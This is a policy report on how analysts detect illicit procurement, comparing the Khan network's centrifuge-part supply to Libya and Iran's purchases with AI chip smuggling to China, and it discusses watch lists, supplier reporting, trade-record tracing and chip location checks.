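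Frequency converters supply the high-frequency alternating current that drives centrifuge motors. Iran's machines need about 1,000 hertz, and export controls start at 600. Many factories use converters to run ordinary motors, so the frequency matters more than the type of product. Vacuum equipment is even harder to judge. The controls cover valves with a bellows seal and a body made of or lined with aluminium or nickel alloy, but experts told the panel that these are a small fraction of the valves in a nuclear plant. Some of the uncontrolled valves resemble those that Iran's petrochemical industry buys.

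Ordinary aluminium meets almost none of the criteria for a good worth watching. The grades that the SCOPE factory bought have many other uses, and Iran can make similar alloy itself, so the material for its centrifuge casings may never cross a border. But the panel investigated three shipments of stronger 7000-series aluminium, which some experts think Iran cannot make well enough. An analyst's list should therefore start with the goods that the particular buyer cannot make.

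### Why knowledge of the network came first

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police listed nine kinds of part from the BBC China, about 25,000 pieces. Malaysian specialists could not identify the parts from photographs. They wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", and that they would need much more of the assembly to identify them. The police concluded that an observer had to know about a secret network supplying Libya before assuming anything about the parts.

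The quantities provided a clue that the photographs did not, because the casings, molecular pumps and crash rings each numbered exactly 2,208. This suggests one of each per machine and a batch for 2,208 machines, about a fifth of Libya's order. An analyst who already suspected centrifuges could have drawn that conclusion, but anyone else would have learned only that a customer in Dubai was building 2,208 machines of an unknown kind.

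The police had reasons to stress the ambiguity, but the UN panel's cases also suggest it. The panel investigated 30 attempted Iranian purchases in its 2013–14 mandate, and only three of the items were on a control list. Governments had stopped the goods because intelligence linked them to banned programmes. In one case, involving bellows, the panel found no connection between the consignee and Iran's nuclear work until a US indictment alleged that he had been buying for the enrichment programme. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of his co-defendants, Sihai Cheng, later pleaded guilty and received nine years in prison. Governments chose which cases to give the panel, so the 30 cases can't show how many purchases a good product list would have caught on its own.

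A reliable tip about a buyer might raise the formula's starting probability from one in 10,000 to one in two, and then even an order for plain aluminium needs explaining. Analysts therefore need a short list of goods that justify a question no matter who orders them, and a long list of ordinary goods to look for among the purchases of people already under suspicion.

### AI hardware, level by level

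The AI hardware supply chain is most concentrated at its start. The Dutch company ASML makes all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It sold 48 in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Nobody needs these machines in bulk, but ASML sells so few that it can keep track of each one.

Older lithography machines are less informative. ASML (2026) reported selling 327 machines of all types in 2025, including 27 used ones, and about a third of its sales were to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, some older machines there have reportedly had grey-market upgrades, so a machine's model may no longer indicate what it can do.

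High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor, comes almost entirely from three companies. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 and Micron's at 18. Few industries other than AI want HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the 2025 supply, by value. They used a similar share of CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processor and memory, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor wafers. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those wafers, but they are also used in phones and personal computers, so an order for them is weak evidence of AI work.

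Because HBM has so few large customers, analysts can also track it by subtracting their estimated use from world supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does this for the four designers. The unexplained share rose to about 38 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling ahead of US controls. But the remainder also includes unused capacity, other designers' purchases and errors in the estimates, so analysts can't identify a buyer from it.

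Packaging is a service, so the thing to watch is the packager's customer list. TSMC still dominates, but Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) describes growing alternatives from ASE, Amkor and Intel. In August 2026 TSMC's CoWoS was fully booked and some orders were reportedly spilling over to Intel's operations in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026). DIGITIMES had forecast that 28 per cent of the year's capacity would be in "CoWoS-like" processes, which an analyst who counted only CoWoS would miss.

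These early stages matter when a country tries to make its own chips, but a buyer who diverts finished chips skips them all. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists shipments by five leading suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents, 65.5 per cent of the total, followed by Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Google and Amazon have made their chips mainly for their own data centres, so a diverted chip is most likely to be Nvidia's.

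Servers are worth watching because the chips usually travel inside them, although many companies build servers and a capable assembler can mount chips in a new chassis. Networking equipment lets thousands of chips train one model together, but every large data centre buys it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect developers to learn to train models across distant sites over slower links.

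Power and cooling are even weaker indicators. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, but cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Liquid cooling might reveal some newer chips, but they think a state could hide the difference. They recommend tracking chips instead of buildings. They were considering a government determined to conceal small clusters, and a company building one huge site would find its power supply much harder to hide.

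| Goods | Makers | Innocent buyers | Amount needed | Replacement | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel | Few | Aerospace firms, toolmakers | Tonnes | Carbon fibre, strong aluminium | By weight |
| Finished rotors | Very few | Almost none | Thousands | None, but buyers can make their own | Easy, if anyone ships them |
| Frequency converters | Many | Factories | Hundreds or more | Upgraded weaker models | By model |
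| Vacuum valves | Many | Petrochemical plants | Thousands | Uncontrolled valves | Difficult |
| Ordinary aluminium | Very many | Most of industry | Hundreds of tonnes | Home production | Impractical |
| EUV machines | One | Advanced chipmakers | Dozens at most | Older machines, with difficulty | Easy |
| HBM | Three | Lawful AI chip designers | Several stacks per chip | Slower memory | From makers' sales |
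| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominant | Lawful AI chip designers | One package per chip | Rival processes | From packagers' orders |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia has about two-thirds | Data centres everywhere | Thousands | Weaker or gaming chips | By serial number |
| Servers | Many | Data centres everywhere | Usually one per eight chips | Another assembler's | By serial number |
| Networking | Several | All large data centres | Grows with the cluster | Slower links | Difficult |
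| Power and cooling | Many | Data centres, heavy industry | Megawatts | Existing sites | Difficult |

### Easy to recognise, hard to single out

An AI chip is much easier to identify than a centrifuge flange. It has a model number and a serial number, an engineer can switch it on and measure its speed, and it can't be passed off as a part for water treatment. A smuggler can cover the logo, but nobody will buy the chip if it no longer works as an AI chip.

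Owning an AI chip is weak evidence of smuggling because most owners are honest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and the organisation's range for chips smuggled to China through 2025 is roughly 2 to 11 per cent of that total. Almost nobody outside the enrichment industry has a lawful reason to own a rotor, so finding one is close to proof of wrongdoing. An analyst who finds an H100 can conclude very little without knowing who owns it, where it is and when it was shipped.

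Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An analyst looking for missing hardware can set most of that aside because its owners are known, but still has to consider who rents it. The computing power held by everyone else is still equivalent to more than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Even inside China, a chip's model has become a weaker sign of diversion. As many as a million H200s could lawfully go there, according to press reports that Epoch AI used in its estimates, though deliveries have been far smaller. Outsiders also count chips less precisely than serial numbers would allow, because chipmakers don't consistently publish unit sales. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

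### When buyers move below the threshold

Control thresholds are public, so a buyer can look them up and order goods that fall below them. The UN Panel of Experts (2011) reported that sanctions had already changed how Iran bought below-threshold goods.

In November 2012 a government stopped several hundred frequency converters on their way to Iran. They ran at up to 400 hertz, well below both the control threshold and what a centrifuge needs. Several experts told the UN Panel of Experts that upgrading some of them would not be difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. Until this is settled, an analyst should add the weaker model to the list, along with anything needed to upgrade it, such as replacement electronics or an engineer's services. For some machine tools, the upgrade needed is software. The controls cover electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks, only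 if they have two or more rotating axes, and that depends on the program that runs them.

Iran has also sought weaker grades of carbon fibre, sometimes saying they were for strengthening concrete. Builders more often use glass fibre, which is cheaper. In such cases analysts should watch for the odd explanation as well as the material.

Officials can close some gaps when they write the rule. The international list covers aluminium "capable of" a given strength before or after heat treatment, so a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering the metal soft and hardening it later. The panel classed one shipment of cylinders as controlled on this basis.

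Other states acquire a controlled product, copy it, and then import only its less sensitive components, according to Albright and colleagues. The watch list should then include those components and the materials and machine tools used to make the copy. The original product should stay on the list, because the copy may fail and the state may try to import the product again.

Sellers have made many of the substitutes for restricted AI chips themselves, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. Analysts should add each such export model to the watch list when it appears and judge it by the work it can do. Gaming processors are another possible substitute. Scher and Thiergart warn that somebody might pool them for training, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice a large attempt. Epoch AI leaves gaming processors out of its Nvidia count, although some AI developers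 use them, so its totals would not show a shift towards them.

Each item added to the watch list brings in more legitimate trade. Aircraft systems commonly run on 400-hertz power, so an alert for every 400-hertz converter would mostly flag airports and repair shops. The analyst can instead narrow the alert with conditions on the recipient, quantity and stated end use. The papers for the 2012 shipment, for example, listed a private individual as the recipient of several hundred industrial converters and gave no end use.

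## Getting manufacturers and distributors to report suspicious orders

Sellers usually learn an order's recipient, quantity and stated end use before any government does. A buyer has to describe the goods to get a price, and the seller can ask questions that a customs officer never gets to ask. If the answers are poor and the seller refuses the order, nothing ships, customs has no record of the attempt, and the buyer tries another seller.

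An analyst can therefore learn from refused enquiries, but not from completed shipments, what a programme still lacks. Several enquiries for the same part may mean the buyer is struggling to get it. Early enquiries often reveal the most, because a buyer learns from each refusal which details to leave out next time.

### From the sales desk to the analyst

Suppose a small trading company asks a manufacturer for 500 vacuum pumps and won't say who will use them. The salesperson should pass the enquiry to the compliance officer, who makes sure the manufacturer obeys export law, along with the original email, any drawings and a note of the customer's answers to questions. The officer looks up the customer's registration and address, checks whether the pumps need a licence, and decides whether to refuse the order, ask for more information or apply for permission to sell.

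If doubts remain, the compliance officer reports the enquiry to the licensing authority, customs or an intelligence service. Officials can compare it with reports from other suppliers and with secret information. An analyst may then find that three firms received enquiries from the same telephone number, each for a different part of the same machine.

Many suspicious enquiries go unreported. Salespeople delete odd emails, and a firm that records only its sales has nothing to search when an investigator asks about a customer it turned away. Firms with trained compliance staff are also likely to send most of the reports, and a determined buyer will prefer firms without them.

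Governments also need to tell sellers about suspicious customers. BIS can formally notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that press reports have linked to possible diversion. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia blocked further sales in June. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Officials may withhold a warning to avoid alerting a suspect, but the seller may then keep shipping.

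### Nuclear suppliers and the IAEA

In 1978 Pakistan's buyers ordered high-frequency inverters (also called frequency converters) from the British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric, saying they were for a textile mill. Britain did not then control such inverters, so the company could ship them without a licence. The order became public when Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked ministers about it, reportedly after a tip from a German middleman who had lost the follow-up business to competitors. Britain then imposed controls, but a first batch had already left, and Pakistan later bought components and assembled inverters itself.

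The manufacturer had the best available evidence, the technical specification, but the warning apparently came from a rival with a grudge. Analysts should welcome such tips and check whether the informant only wants to damage a competitor.

At the German vacuum company Leybold, the problem was former staff who knew the trade. Gotthard Lerch had worked there before the Malaysian police named him in connection with Libya's order, and a German court convicted him in 2008 for his part in the Libyan project. Such a person knows which specifications will alarm a compliance officer and which suppliers ask the fewest questions. After scandals over its exports, Leybold adopted a policy in the early 1990s that put non-proliferation ahead of sales, and it later worked with the German authorities on suspicious enquiries.

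The exposure of Khan's network persuaded the IAEA that it needed this kind of information too. In 2004 it set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade, which began asking governments to put it in touch with manufacturers willing to share suspicious enquiries. The scheme is voluntary because the agency has no power to demand a private company's correspondence. Even the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires states to report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment but not enquiries or most dual-use sales.

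Inspectors can compare a purchase enquiry with what the buyer's state has declared. If a country says it has no enrichment programme, a request from one of its companies for centrifuge-grade valves needs explaining. But the request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the valves, and a front company may use an address in a country whose government knows nothing about it. The IAEA keeps the companies' identities and reports confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the number of participating firms with the number of cases they helped to open. The scheme also misses suppliers in states that decline to cooperate, and a careful buyer would look for those suppliers.

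### Warning signs in an order for AI chips

In May 2025 BIS published guidance for sellers, freight forwarders and banks on how smugglers divert AI chips and what should make a seller suspicious. Thea Kendler, who had recently headed export administration at the bureau, called the guidance a "significant increase" in what the government expects of companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official*.

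Morrison Foerster found many of the guidance's warning signs in the prosecutions that followed. The main signs are listed below, with checks a seller could make and innocent explanations it should allow for.

| Warning sign | Possible check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has no history in computing | Staff, past projects, earlier purchases | A new company is entering the business |
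| Data centre lacks power, cooling or space | Electricity contract, site visit | Building work is unfinished |
| Freight forwarder appears as the final recipient | Address where the servers will run | The forwarder is storing them until the site is ready |
| Payer has no visible part in the deal | Ownership and loan papers | A parent company or lender is paying |
| Customer wants new labels or packaging | Reason given, description on export papers | A reseller uses its own brand |

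A single warning sign seldom justifies refusing an order, but the alleged schemes often combined several. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions described its chips as low-technology consumer goods and sold them to companies with no apparent history of using such equipment. Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Florida, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A few phone calls might have raised doubts about either firm.

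A better-funded smuggler can pass every check in the table. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies two likely routes for large-scale smuggling. In one, smugglers set up genuine cloud companies in third countries, buy servers in bulk and re-export only some of them. Such a company could have engineers, a powered building and paying customers, and a visiting salesperson would see working machines.

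### How far the chip maker can see

In the other route CNAS describes, shell companies buy smaller quantities from resellers. Chip dealers in China told reporters they work with several distributors at once, so each distributor may see only a small order, and the chip maker, further up the chain, sees even less.

Each firm in the chain also tends to rely on the previous firm's paperwork. A distributor accepts the customer's letter about the end user, the server manufacturer accepts the distributor's assurance, and the chip maker accepts the manufacturer's. All of them can therefore have complete files based on the same false letter. CNAS recommends that chip companies require distributors to run checks as strict as their own and tell BIS what they are doing.

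Nvidia visits some customers' sites after shipment so that it doesn't rely on paperwork alone. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had led the company to stop selling to it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Two days before that testimony, according to a summary by House Republicans that Gioino cites, Huang could not recall or did not know why the sales had stopped, or what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

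Unopened boxes are a good reason to send BIS a report, even though they don't prove diversion, because officials can compare the visit's findings with the customer's other purchases. Inspections can miss diversion even when the boxes have been opened. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies. Inspectors would learn more by choosing machines at random, switching them on and reading the identity stored in each chip instead of the number on a sticker.

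### Reasons to stay quiet

A seller who reports a customer probably loses the order, and a competitor may take it. The penalty for saying nothing is uncertain and may come years later, but it can be large. In July 2025, a leading American supplier of chip design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a blacklisted Chinese entity. According to CNAS, several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

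American law gives companies reasons to investigate their customers and reasons not to. BIS can penalise a company that broke the rules unknowingly, which encourages careful checks. But General Prohibition 10 restricts what a company may do with goods once it knows that a violation has happened or is about to happen. A firm that confirms its suspicions may have to abandon a profitable customer, so some managers may prefer not to find out. The regulations partly deal with this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

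Insiders may also profit from the diversion. A salesperson on commission gains from a large order whoever the real buyer is. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, who has pleaded not guilty. An employee who reports a suspicious order through the usual managers may be reporting it to the person who arranged the sale. Companies therefore need to let employees report directly to the board, and governments need to accept reports from individuals.

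Nvidia's public position has changed considerably. In 2025 Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted that remark alongside later indictments in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, written after American prosecutors had charged six men within three weeks in the spring of 2026. Evidence already existed in 2025, when Singapore charged three people in February in a fraud case involving servers and, by CNAS's count, six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling by June.

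At the December 2026 hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He also told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

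Nvidia's defence rests on what it believed about its customers. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. That may be true, and the Supermicro indictment does not name Nvidia as a defendant. But his 2025 statement covered all diversion, while his answer about Megaspeed concerned only one customer. A chief executive who publicly denies a problem can also discourage employees from reporting it.

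Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Even if she was not a spy, the relationship is a reason for someone other than the chief executive to decide whether a customer is safe.

Nvidia announced a larger compliance programme on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with House members. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, and the board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia would share information with the government. Reporting to the board matters most here, because it lets the compliance officer raise concerns there even when the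 chief executive wants the sale.

### Licences for five more countries

An exporter that needs a licence must tell the government about a sale before the goods leave. When ALX allegedly labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia and Singapore, those destinations did not require a licence, so the paperwork looked valid and BIS had no application to examine. The November 2026 rule covers those two countries as well as Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Under it, BIS can ask who the end user is before shipment, and a record of the application remains even if BIS refuses it or the exporter withdraws it.

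Exporters must also report sales to the exempt US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. A large American cloud company may operate thousands of chips in Malaysia, and without these reports BIS would have trouble separating its purchases from those of other buyers.

The accompanying rule on remote access could also reveal existing arrangements. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator that applies will have to disclose a customer BIS may not have known about. Some operators may hesitate, because BIS has made what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements were legal, and applying could look like an admission that they broke the rules.

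Smugglers can still lie on an application or move to a country outside the five, such as Taiwan. Prosecutors there charged nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced servers reached China. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Resale notices and rewards for informants

A licence covers a proposed transaction, but an analyst also needs to know who owns the chip a year later. CNAS proposes that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, and argues that the bureau could do this under its existing powers. If a chip turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could start with the last registered owner instead of tracing sales forward from the factory.

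Smugglers won't file honest notices. The scheme would still help if legitimate resellers refused to buy chips without a complete ownership record, because a missing notice would then lower a chip's resale value and give investigators a lead. Enforcement would be hardest against small foreign dealers who need nothing more from an American supplier.

Rewards for informants could bring in information that no document contains, such as who staged an inspection or where the real servers went. CNAS wants Congress to copy the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. At those rates an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty, which might outweigh the risk of losing their career. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a programme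 in April 2025.

CNAS says the SEC programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. It calculated this range by dividing the $2.2 billion paid to informants by the highest and lowest reward rates, so the figure doesn't show how much the regulator would have collected without their help. Rewards may work less well against smuggling, because an SEC informant can often point to a company with money to pay a fine, while a shell company in Hong Kong may have none. They would therefore do most to expose wrongdoing at large firms. CNAS also suggests allowing private people to sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

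### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS audits use the software's records and that it covers more than 100,000 data centre chips so far. That is a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a single quarter. Nvidia will now make the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out its chips.

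One way to check a location is to send the chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, because otherwise another machine could answer for it. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested, and a missing reply may only mean that the owner switched the chip off or disconnected it from the internet.

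Location checks would give investigators a list of chips that have stopped responding and the customers who last had them. The checks would not reveal who is using a chip that has stayed where it should be, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting it over the internet.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond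 to a request for comment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. In early December it was not yet law, and members of Congress were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January by 369 votes to 22. That act would give BIS explicit authority over cloud use of controlled chips, and Nvidia now supports making the remote access rules law.

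How much investigators would learn from the Chip Security Act depends on which security mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Under the committee's version, the department would have up to a year to require one on exported chips, and it could be a timed signal, an inspection or a statement from the company. A company statement would be one more document for a smuggler to forge, while a signal would provide a measurement that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Inspections fall somewhere between. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" visits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date in advance could bring in borrowed or dummy servers.

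## Tracing front companies and shipments through trade records

When sellers report nothing, analysts can look for a purchase in records that governments and carriers keep for their own purposes. A bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for cargo, names the sender and the recipient. A customs entry adds a description of the goods, their declared value and a product code. Company registries list directors and addresses. Some of these records are free, and commercial data firms sell many of the rest.

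National trade statistics are less useful because they don't include company names. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The jump gave analysts a reason to look at Malaysia, but a boom in Malaysian data centres would also have caused it.

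### From one known firm to the next

Investigators usually start with a firm that has already been exposed. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks. The project's analysts took companies known for illicit nuclear buying in one country, identified their foreign suppliers, and looked for other buyers in that country that used the same suppliers. This method works best for specialised goods with few makers. The analysts also searched by the product codes on export control lists, but the codes were too broad to reveal new suspects.

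The project used machine learning to find 50 new leads in more than four million records. During its two years, the US government added at least ten companies and people that the project had identified to an export control list. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many leads were wrong.

Next, the analyst compares firms' directors, addresses, phone numbers, websites and former names to find hidden connections. Court papers in an American smuggling case describe Fortune Global, a Hong Kong company, as the buyer. On paper, one person owns it, but The Wire China used the court papers and the companies' websites to identify a Shenzhen logistics firm as its apparent controller.

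A detail shared by two companies is stronger evidence of a connection when few unrelated firms share it. Two companies with the same private mobile number probably have the same manager. A shared address means almost nothing if it belongs to an agent who registers companies for thousands of clients. Shared directors can also be weak evidence in a large conglomerate. China's Poly Group has more than 2,900 companies in over 100 sectors, according to C4ADS findings quoted by OODA Loop, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with weapons.

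An address alone can also be revealing. In a case about aluminium tubing sent towards Malaysia, American investigators looked up the Brussels metals company that was supposed to receive it. They found no metal-handling facilities at its address, which was apparently in a residential area, according to King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes*.

The analyst then matches goods entering a transshipment hub with goods leaving it, using dates, weights, package counts and descriptions. C4ADS (2024) and the *New York Times* found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan. The company had also sent "similar" hardware to a recipient in Beijing. But a distributor may stock many machines of one type, so only serial numbers would prove that the same servers made both journeys.

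Quantities help match imports to re-exports when serial numbers are missing. A firm that imports 100 servers and re-exports 40 should be able to account for the other 60. If it re-exports 100 and has no other supplier, the evidence that they are the same servers is much stronger.

Before calling a shipment diversion, the analyst should test the innocent explanations by looking for the paperwork each would create. A machine sent away for repair should come back, a licensed export should have a licence, and a transfer between two branches of one company should appear in both sets of accounts. Outsiders often can't obtain these papers. Deccan Herald's *India, Pakistan nuclear procurement networks larger than thought, study shows* notes that C4ADS (2020), which mapped nuclear supply chains in the two countries, did not suggest that the companies it named had broken the law.

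### Bikar's invoices and 300 tonnes of aluminium

SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya, bought its aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia in Singapore. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, obtained several hundred documents about this trade in 2004 and reproduced a few of them in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). Analysts can use the documents to work out how many centrifuge parts the 300 tonnes of aluminium in the Malaysian police report represent.

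One delivery note lists an aluminium tube 2,300 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE made two outer casings for L-2 centrifuges from each such tube. Aluminium weighs about 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, so the weight of a tube is

π ÷ 4 × (0.212² − 0.168²) × 2.3 × 2,700 ≈ 82 kg.

The 2,208 casings seized from the BBC China would have needed 1,104 tubes, or about 90 tonnes of aluminium. Casings for all 10,000 machines in Libya's order would have needed about 408 tonnes. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes, far more than the seized casings required but not enough for the whole order. That would have yielded about 7,400 casings if SCOPE had made nothing else from it.

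The true number must be lower, because SCOPE also made other parts and some of the metal arrived as solid bar. Some tubes were also defective. In March 2002 Bikar asked one of its brokers for a discount because the quality of about 20 per cent of the tubes delivered was poor. Even so, the gap between 90 and 300 tonnes justifies looking for parts that were not on the ship, and IAEA inspectors did find earlier deliveries in Libya.

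The police account mentioned only alloys that needed no export licence, but the invoices also show that in June 2002 Bikar billed Urs Tinner at SCOPE for tubes of 7075, a stronger alloy that is on the dual-use control lists. The tubes were blanks for the rotors of the older L-1 centrifuge, and another Malaysian company near SCOPE machined them. The police may have been right that SCOPE made only stationary parts, but Malaysia's role in the supply chain went further.

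A November 2001 delivery note for metal shows how a buyer's address can mislead about where goods went. It names the buyer as Prisma Wibawa, the Malaysian company renamed SCOPE that December. Tinner is listed as the contact, although the police dated his full-time consultancy to the following April. The metal went to Switzerland, where a firm called Kirag made it into motor housings.

Accounts of who received SCOPE's parts also conflict. Its parent company told reporters that all four shipments of finished parts had gone to Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai, under a contract worth $3.4 million, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, the same amount at the exchange rate then. But the factory records the police examined listed a different recipient, Aryash Trading Company. The Inspector General of Police also published a packing list addressed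 to Gulf Technical Industries for goods that, on Tinner's instructions, went to a third Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory.

Three recipients for one order would have justified a search of the Dubai registry, even though companies often have legitimate reasons to sign a contract through one firm and take delivery through another. The police believed that Peter Griffin, whom Tahir accused of planning Libya's machine shop, had once owned Gulf Technical Industries. An analyst who already knew Griffin's name could have connected SCOPE to Khan's suppliers through him, even though none of SCOPE's shipping papers mentioned Libya.

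### How many centrifuges the parts were for

The police list of parts seized from the ship provides another estimate, which doesn't depend on the weight of the metal.

| Part | Number seized | Number per casing |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 | 1.00 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 | 1.00 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 | 1.00 |
| Positioner | 10,549 | 4.78 |
| Flange | 4,525 | 2.05 |
| Top end | 1,680 | 0.76 |
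| Stationary tube | 1,056 | 0.48 |
| Top spacer | 608 | 0.28 |
| Clamp holder | 400 | 0.18 |

The three identical totals point to matching sets, but to turn sets into centrifuges an analyst needs to know how many of each part a machine contains:

number of machines = number of parts ÷ parts per machine.

A centrifuge has one outer casing, which suggests that the batch was for 2,208 machines, or 22 per cent of Libya's order. If the design had used two of each part, the same totals would have been enough for only 1,104 machines, or 11 per cent. A drawing or a complete machine would show how many of each part the design used, and Libya already had two L-2s.

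The flanges fit this reading, since two per machine would leave 109 spares. The positioners are harder to explain, because four per machine would leave 1,717 spares and five would leave the batch 491 short. At one per machine, the top spacers would be enough for only 608 machines. The missing spacers may have travelled in an earlier shipment or in the container that the searchers missed, or SCOPE may not have finished them. The police list also left out some of the 14 types of part that the factory had made.

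Whatever the batch size, Libya could not have assembled any centrifuges from the seized boxes, because they contained no rotors. Given the earlier deliveries, SCOPE may also have made more than the batch size indicates.

### AI chips in customs and university records

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) applied this kind of tracing to AI chips, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months.

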